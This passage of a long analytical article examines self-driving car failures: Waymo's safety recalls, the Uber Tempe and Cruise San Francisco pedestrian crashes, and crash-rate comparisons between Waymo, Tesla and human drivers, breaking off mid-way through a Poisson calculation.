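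| May 2026 | Drove on after detecting floodwater | Seen correctly, handled wrongly | 3,791 | 1 event |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Not recognised, or given too little weight | 3,871 | 13 entries |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Apparently the same | 4,488 | 11 entries |
| November 2026 | Moved off after an officer's signal to stop | Officer hidden, then handled wrongly | 4,488 | 1 collision |

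The published accounts of these events mention no injuries. Waymo explains each cause in a few sentences and provides no sensor recordings, so the sorting in the table depends on the company's own account.

### Thin barriers across the road

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers either to how its system detected the object or to how it responded, but doesn't say how many collisions each caused. This is the only one of the eight recalls in which the sensors themselves may have failed to detect a solid obstacle in the car's path.

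A thin chain is hard for cameras, lidar and radar to detect. Suppose a chain one centimetre thick hangs across a driveway. If a car's lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 10 centimetres apart at 30 metres, so most can pass above or below the chain. In a camera image, the chain may be only about a pixel thick. Metal reflects radio waves, but such a small object returns a weak echo, and simple radars handle stationary objects badly. Thinness is therefore a common cause of errors in all three sensors, much as fog is for cameras and lidar. Higher-resolution sensors would probably help more than another kind of sensor.

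A gate is much larger, so those collisions are more likely to have begun with the car's response.

NHTSA cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency, the last on 11 December 2024. That is about one every seven weeks for two years. Waymo improved its software several times, ending with a release it rolled out to all its cars between 7 November and 26 December 2024. It says this release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but doesn't claim to have eliminated them. The last known collision happened during that rollout, and Waymo doesn't say which version the car was running.

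### Detected, but given too little weight

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo drove down an alley in Phoenix to collect a passenger. Wooden utility poles stood along the alley at road level, with no kerb in front of them. The car hit one at 8 miles an hour as it pulled over, according to *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024).

The car had detected the pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explains that its perception system had assigned the pole a low "damage score". The name suggests that the score estimates how much harm a collision would do. A robotaxi needs such an estimate because stopping for every plastic bag would be hazardous.

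A collision could happen only if the pole had a low damage score and stood in the car's intended path, with no other object nearby that the car would steer around. The map also had to lack a "hard road edge" between the pole and the drivable surface. The map could have acted as a backup, since Waymo prepares it in advance and it doesn't depend on what the sensors detect during a drive, but in this alley it failed along with the damage score. Waymo corrected both, and every car had the new software and map by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

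Another sensor would probably not have prevented this. Lidar measures a pole's position and shape very well, but the relevant property was its rigidity, which none of the three modalities measures directly. Scoring more objects as dangerous would also make the car brake for more harmless ones, the same trade-off Tesla faces with its braking threshold.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

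The cars drove between the cones, and Waymo reports no collisions with them. The software therefore probably detected each cone as an object to avoid but did not conclude that a row of them closed the lane. A lidar can locate a cone to within centimetres and a camera can show that it is orange, but the software has to infer the closure from how the cones are arranged, so more measurements of each cone would add little.

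Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. By 29 June it had updated every car to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down when one might be present. Slowing down could reduce the harm even when the car recognises the zone late.

### A truck that moved the wrong way

The pickup truck in Phoenix is a clearer case of a car that correctly located an object but mispredicted its path. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards while driving straight along a shared turn lane. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo describes the pickup as sitting at an angle, partly in the next lane. The wheels on its rearmost axle were turned, so it did not line up behind the tow truck. A Waymo approaching from behind in the next lane struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several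 minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup.

Waymo says only that its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. A simple model shows how that could lead to a collision. Suppose the software assumes that a vehicle travels in the direction its body points. If a truck is angled 15 degrees to the lane but moves straight along it at 10 metres a second, the software predicts that the truck will shift about 5 metres sideways in two seconds, which is more than a lane's width. The truck actually stays in its lane, and a car that planned to use the space the truck was predicted to leave drives into it.

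This error can happen even when lidar correctly measures a truck's position and radar correctly measures its speed. Another sensor would only confirm the truck's current position. Checking earlier predictions against new measurements might have helped more, because after a second or two the pickup would still have been in a lane that the system had predicted it would be leaving.

Both contacts were at low relative speed. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024, and reported the recall on 13 February, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement.

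### Seen correctly, handled wrongly

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then passed the bus to get out of the way, an error the priority-vehicle features had not caused before. The car had detected the bus and responded to it, and the mistake started in prediction, so a fourth kind of sensor would have made no difference.

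Waymo says it knows of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. It also says the cars' sensors could still detect pedestrians while passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but the law makes drivers stop because a bus can hide a child until the last moment, and it hides the child from cameras, lidar and radar alike. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one incident in Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

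On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car slowed down but kept going. A sensor that measured the water's depth could have shown whether it was safe to cross, but the car already had enough information to stop. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places where flooding was likely. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

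Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes another case, in which a Waymo had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The recall notice, as summarised in 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), covers software older than an update of 17 September 2026. Cars running the older software might not stay stopped after stopping for an officer's hand signal.

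Adding another sensor to the same car would help little, because cameras and lidar both need a clear line of sight and radar can't reliably read a hand signal. The software has to store an officer's instruction to stop and keep the car stopped until someone tells it to go. Waymo completed its update on 6 November.

### The errors that are missing from the list

Waymo doesn't attribute any of these errors to darkness, glare or fog, whereas glare and fog are central to NHTSA's open investigation of Tesla. This is roughly what one would expect if lidar and radar work as intended, since they would make errors caused by the physical limits of a single sensor rarer but leave errors in interpreting the scene.

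It isn't strong evidence, though. Waymo chooses where and in what weather its cars drive, while Tesla owners can use FSD in many more places. Recalls also cover only the problems that Waymo or NHTSA identified as defects. Comparing errors per mile in similar conditions would provide much better evidence.

The low severity of these incidents should also be interpreted with caution. The collisions with the pickup and the pole happened at low speed, and nobody was inside the car that reached the flood. Passing a school bus or driving at speed past construction workers could have caused far more harm. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and Claims Journal lists federal investigations of that crash separately from these recalls. Uber and Cruise had severe crashes in cars that also carried lidar and radar.

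### One release, thousands of cars

The second Waymo hit the pickup because it had the same software as the first and was in almost the same situation. Suppose one human driver in 100 would misjudge a truck towed at that angle and hit it. If drivers err independently, the chance that two in a row hit it is one in 10,000. Now suppose two robotaxis each have the same one-in-100 chance, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because they share software. The chance that both hit the truck is then 0.01² + 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.009, which is roughly one in 110.

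The freeway events clustered in the same way, with five cars entering construction zones in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Waymo might have prevented some of these repeats by warning every other car nearby after one hit a towed truck or drove into a closed lane. Waymo's changes in June 2026 included better ways to identify planned construction zones in advance and more help from remote staff when a car enters one.

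A large fleet also encounters rare errors quickly. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. NHTSA opened the investigation after one incident in Atlanta, but considered earlier incidents very likely given that mileage. Waymo had widely installed the faulty release by mid-September and finished replacing it on 17 November. In those nine weeks its cars would have driven around 18 million miles, or about 1.5 million miles per citation. The real error rate was higher, because police don't see every violation. For example, Waymo's first known event, on 22 September, led to no citation.

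Such a rate is hard to detect in testing. If an error occurs at random once in 1.5 million miles, a trial of 300,000 miles has about an 18% chance of producing it. Testers can improve those odds by seeking out school buses, but only if they already suspect that school buses are a problem.

The same distribution system can remove an error from every car faster than any company could retrain 3,000 human drivers. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus problem in October, and on 30 October the company decided to send out a correction without waiting for its normal release. Waymo began sending it to cars gradually on 5 November, which gave engineers a chance to notice a bad update before the whole fleet had it. The last car received the correction 56 days after the first known event. For the pickup, this took 32 days.

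Waymo seems to fix errors faster when the cause is narrow. The pickup and pole errors involved unusual combinations of conditions that engineers could reproduce. Chains and gates come in many shapes and appear in many kinds of light, and Waymo needed two years to fix the errors involving them.

### Errors that came back

Two of the errors returned after Waymo reported fixing them. In December 2025 the company said it believed its software changes for school buses were sufficient, and it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The request cited 19 incidents in Austin, and NHTSA's defects office had asked Waymo about it.

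Austin's schools were already reporting violations after the software changes. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* reports five in November and one on 1 December. Some of the cars involved in November may not yet have had the new software, but every car had it by 1 December.

The best-documented repeat, which involved no crash, occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather. A Waymo stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026),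 a preliminary report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

The January violation may have been a new error with the same outcome. The correction stopped cars from prioritizing a bus's progress over staying stopped, but in January the car moved because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. The assistant was in effect a separate channel that Waymo's system allowed to overrule the car's decision to wait. A rule that kept the car stopped if either the software or the assistant detected active signals might have prevented the violation, provided the software had enough evidence of them. It would also leave more cars stuck behind buses that had switched their signals off.

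On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review covering 2,895 cars. The agency found that most of the school bus incidents in its earlier investigation had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the fix. The review will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) also reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. That suggests improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and citations leave out violations that police don't pursue.

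The freeway error recurred even more clearly. Waymo's cars had resumed freeway driving on 25 June with software meant to recognise construction zones. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to such lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

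The next day, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), a Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, so Waymo evidently doesn't expect the newer sensors to solve the problem. Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

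## Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023: severe crashes despite lidar and radar

The collisions in Waymo's recalls happened at low speed, with no reported injuries, but errors after detection can also be severe. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by GM's subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck, then dragged her about 20 feet. Both cars had cameras, lidar and radar, and both had detected the person several seconds before hitting her.

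To avoid a crash, a self-driving car's software has to do several things correctly. It must sense that something is there, classify it (as a pedestrian, for instance), predict where it will go, and respond, such as by braking.

### Tempe, second by second

Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was driving itself at night on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph speed limit, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The table uses data from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

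| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement | Car and driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | No response |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane | No response |
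| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert, plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | – | – | Driver starts to steer |

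The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) away. Even under Uber's fairly gentle braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The sensors therefore detected her early enough for the car to stop, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian.

### Why each new label erased her movement

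Uber's software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

Each time the software changed its label for Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Suppose someone walks across a road at 1.5 metres a second. Two positions measured a second apart give her speed and direction, and so predict that she will cross a four-metre lane in under three seconds. If the software deletes the first position, the remaining one doesn't show whether she is walking or standing still.

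One of these resets occurred when lidar took over from radar. The radar's first detection included a speed estimate, but 0.4 seconds later the lidar registered the pedestrian as an unknown object with no history or speed. The speed estimate might not have revealed that she was crossing, because the Doppler effect doesn't capture sideways movement. But the system should have added the lidar's measurement to the radar's track instead of replacing the track.

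When a label lasted long enough for the software to build a new movement history, the software assigned her the wrong goal, because it expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" in the next lane to stay there. Even the correct label, "pedestrian", might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. The software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed movement, but only if the label stayed the same.

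The error was repeatable because it was built into every Uber test car that ran the same software. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB found that Uber trained its safety drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks. Drivers said they had encountered such pedestrians. Presumably, in those encounters, the driver intervened, the pedestrian kept clear, or the software labelled the pedestrian consistently.

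### The delay before braking

The software first predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber was concerned that false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The driver was supposed to intervene, but the car gave no alert when the delay began.

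After that second, the car would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if braking hard would make the impact less severe.

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, and about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. The table gives rough estimates of the effects different changes would have had, assuming Herzberg moved as she did.

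| Change to the software | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 39 mph |
| Brakes hard from 1.2 seconds, within Uber's limits | About 31 mph |
| The same, but braking builds up four times as fast | About 22 mph |
| Predicts her path at 2.6 seconds and brakes within Uber's limits | None: stops about 8 metres short |

With only the one-second delay removed, the car still would not have braked hard, because by then it could no longer avoid her within its limits. It would only have sounded the alert a second earlier. The bad prediction caused the collision, and the rule against braking to reduce an impact made it more severe. At 22 miles an hour, the car would have had about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 39.

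### The driver and the disabled backup

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone.

Four nights later, a police officer driving the same SUV slowly could see a similarly dressed person from 637 feet away. At the speed of the crash, the SUV would have taken about ten seconds to cover that distance. The officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. In autumn 2017, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

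Volvo's own emergency braking, which used a camera and radar, could also have served as a backup, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Adding sensors was therefore part of the reason the car lost a separate system that could detect pedestrians.

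In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. It started braking only 1.4 seconds before the time of the actual impact, but slowing the car gave her more time to walk clear. These results may be optimistic, because the simulations assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling near the top speed at which the system was designed to handle pedestrians. Even so, a working camera-and-radar system would probably have done better than Uber's larger set of sensors with flawed software.

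### San Francisco: the first impact

Much of what is known about the San Francisco crash comes from a document that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that GM was also Quinn Emanuel's client, and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

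The empty robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against her signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

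In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, safety researcher Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two investigations. The main events are below, timed from the robotaxi's impact.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | Robotaxi starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan suggest a collision |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
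| −0.3 | Software correctly labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | Robotaxi commands its brakes and steering |
| 0 | Robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Cruise's software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other, so the robotaxi did not slow down when their predicted paths crossed. Earlier, the robotaxi had sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles an hour while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be clear in time. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for pedestrians in crosswalks.

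Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian, and that a reasonable human driver probably would have hit her too. Koopman replies that, by Exponent's own calculation, a braking command at the moment she landed in the lane would have prevented contact. The robotaxi issued that command about half a second later. Requiring an instant response is a very strict standard, and Koopman accepts in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that some delay may be unavoidable.

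The robotaxi's speed is a stronger argument. If it had still been travelling at 13.5 miles an hour when she landed 21.5 feet ahead, it would have hit her at about 6 miles an hour instead of 18.6, assuming the same half-second delay and the braking performance implied by Exponent's figures. Slowing down for a developing hazard would have reduced the harm, even if the software reacted no faster.

### Why the robotaxi pulled over

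Classification mattered less in San Francisco than in Tempe. The software intermittently lost track of the pedestrian as she tumbled, but Cruise had designed it to treat an unidentified object in the road as a possible person. The robotaxi braked because it detected "occupied space" ahead. It slowed mostly after impact, when its left front wheel had already run over her.

The software then used tracking data from just before the impact to work out which part of the car had hit her. At that point, the robotaxi's own body hid most of her from the lidar. According to Cruise's filing, only her raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane, was in view. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

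That mistake changed the response because the robotaxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but was supposed to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision. Although it was already in that lane, its map had the edge mislabelled, so the software did not accept the location as a place to stop. The robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping, with the pedestrian underneath.

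The robotaxi had contacted Cruise's remote assistance centre but did not wait for an answer. Staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the dragging had begun. Pulling over quickly reduces the disruption from a minor collision, but it can greatly increase the harm in a rare severe one. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have programmed the quick pullover because officials and the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic, though the investigation does not give this as the reason.

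The robotaxi stopped because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement, making one rear wheel turn at a different speed from the others, and the software treated this difference as a fault. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed sensors therefore limited the harm, although the software never recognised that someone was trapped.

She survived with severe injuries. The published investigations don't establish how much of the harm came from the Nissan, the robotaxi's first impact or the dragging, but the dragging was the most avoidable of the three. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and stopped to investigate. If Cruise had made its cars stay still after any collision with a possible pedestrian, the robotaxi would not have dragged her, even with the wrong impact location and the map error.

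### Whether more sensors would have helped

A sensor beneath the Cruise car could have detected the trapped pedestrian directly. Adding one would have improved coverage rather than sensor diversity. The car's body would probably have blocked the view of another type of sensor mounted beside the lidar as well.

The existing sensors had recorded enough for the robotaxi to avoid dragging the pedestrian. Koopman notes that a camera on the left side captured her legs, and according to Exponent, her feet and lower legs stayed in its view from the collision until the robotaxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not label or track them. An extra sensor would have helped only if Cruise had also trained the software to recognise a trapped person, or programmed it to stop whenever something was under the vehicle.

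In Tempe, a sensor that distinguished people from vehicles more reliably, perhaps a heat-sensing camera, might have kept the software's label for Herzberg stable. But even without one, the software could have calculated that she was crossing the road if it had kept the measurements it already had.

The sensors were still relevant. Herzberg becomes visible in the recording from the Uber's forward camera only about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away, slightly too close to stop within Uber's braking limits. Radar and lidar detected her more than three seconds before she became visible in that recording.

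The comparison isn't exact, because a neural network might find a person in camera data before a human viewer can see one. The NTSB also found that people at the site could see much better than the video suggests. Still, lidar and radar probably gave the Uber valuable extra time. In Tesla's fatal crash in glare, by contrast, the camera's view may have been inadequate.

Sensing contributed to the severity of the Cruise crash because the lidar's blocked view led the system to misidentify where the impact occurred. But the software also treated that location as reliable enough to justify moving the car, when it could have treated suddenly losing track of a nearby pedestrian as a reason to stay still.

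### What each company repaired

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and accounts for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It brakes without the one-second delay, even when braking can only reduce the impact, and the braking can build up four times as fast.

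Uber also worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system active. They changed the frequency of Uber's radars and added a rule for conflicting brake commands. Uber put a second employee back in each car and began monitoring the driver's attention in real time.

When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away. It started braking more than four seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided her. This suggests that better software could have prevented the crash, though Uber designed the changes knowing which crash they had to prevent. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 miles an hour, when the car has more time to respond.

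The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show officials the full video but had not pointed out the dragging, and that internet problems may have kept them from seeing it.

In November, Cruise recalled the software that chose how its cars responded to a collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* covers 950 driving systems, all with this software. Cruise developed an update for cases in which a car pulled over when it should have stayed still, and installed it in its supervised test fleet, according to a company statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International.

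The recall addressed the dragging but not the robotaxi's behaviour before the first impact. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. The agency cited two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. If Cruise's cars regularly sped up towards people they expected to clear the lane, changing how the cars behaved after a collision would not fix that.

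### Why two crashes don't give a rate

Cruise said the San Francisco crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen at random, one in five million miles is consistent with a true rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether the cars were safer for pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman also points out that rarity doesn't make a risk acceptable if the harm is severe.

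Uber's earlier crashes gave little indication of how severe the Tempe crash would be. Between September 2016 and that crash, its cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber. The Uber hit something in only two. In one, it hit a bent bollard, and in the other, it hit a parked car after the safety driver steered away from an oncoming vehicle.

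The two investigations also can't show whether lidar and radar reduced the number of severe crashes. That would require comparing the cars' crashes and mileage with those of similar cars without the sensors, driven in similar places. Neither investigation covers the pedestrians whom Uber's and Cruise's cars avoided because of lidar or radar.

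## Crash rates of Waymo and Tesla robotaxis

Waymo has now driven enough miles without a human driver to provide useful crash rates, while Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar and Tesla's rely on cameras, so comparing the two fleets seems like an obvious way to measure how the extra sensors affect crash rates.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 220 million miles. Waymo's safety page now lists a 95% reduction over 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver. The table's counts for the first three outcomes are calculated from Waymo's percentages, and Waymo publishes the other counts directly.

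| Crashes with | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious or fatal injury | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. There were only three serious crashes, but even after allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

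Waymo's injury crashes also seem milder. About 1.6% of them caused a serious or fatal injury, compared with 5.7% of those in the human benchmark. Chance alone would not easily explain the gap, though some of it could come from Waymo reporting minor injuries more completely than people do.

Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, and single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97%. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, and they make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. In many of these, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo, which better sensors on the Waymo can do little to prevent.

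### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the expected human crashes in four steps:

1. They collect police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars' miles are in the total, so both cars have to be in the crash count. The choice matters a lot: in 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
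3. They adjust for where Waymo drives. Suppose people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive equally in both. Their average is four. If Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 5.2.
4. They raise the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Without the fourth step, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The researchers don't make this correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's advantage a little.

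The benchmark can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage records don't include it. It also excludes freeways, so it doesn't cover the closed lanes that led to Waymo's recent recalls.

DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026) collects several outside criticisms. Henry Liu, a professor who studies self-driving technology, objects that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, and that it controls which data it releases. Koopman notes that Waymo drives about half of its California miles without passengers, so fewer people are in the car to be injured. Waymo replies that airbag-deployment crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, and its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

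The blog itself raises the objection that robotaxis replace taxi drivers, who may be safer than average. A New York report in July 2026 found that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was about 1.5 times that of the city's for-hire drivers, but its publishers withdrew the analysis within days because of discrepancies in the city's data.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare Waymo's rate reliably with that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Waymo had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, while American drivers average one death per 80 million. Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either crash. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take about two billion miles.

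### The IIHS study

Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for unreported crashes, whereas IIHS removed minor incidents from the robotaxi figures. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how its researchers cleaned up the reports that companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers deleted hundreds of redundant records, then removed incidents that happened off public roads, happened without the automation engaged, or did not involve a real crash. Until a rule change in 2025, a car that scraped its underside while entering a parking lot counted as having crashed. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They answered yes whenever an airbag had deployed, and no if, for example, someone complained of pain but left the scene.

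TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives crash rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and 4.06 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The comparison includes only the 22% of crashes that met its criteria. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

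With 64 crashes, the overall reduction could be between about 60% and 76% because of chance alone. The researchers' judgement about which crashes to count could matter more. If they had been stricter with Waymo and counted twice as many crashes, the reduction would still have been 37%.

IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had just started, its crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

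The study gives crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company volunteers its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* explains that researchers can't compare companies or technologies without that mileage. Tesla has since published some totals, which allow a rough calculation.

### Tesla's early figure, worked through

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Each car carried a safety monitor who could intervene. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* reported nine crashes from July to November in about 500,000 miles, or one per 55,000 miles.

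Nine is a small number, and the same cars could have had six crashes or thirteen with different luck. If crashes happen at random and μ is the number to expect over some distance, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *n*:

P(*n*) = e^(−μ) μⁿ / *n*!

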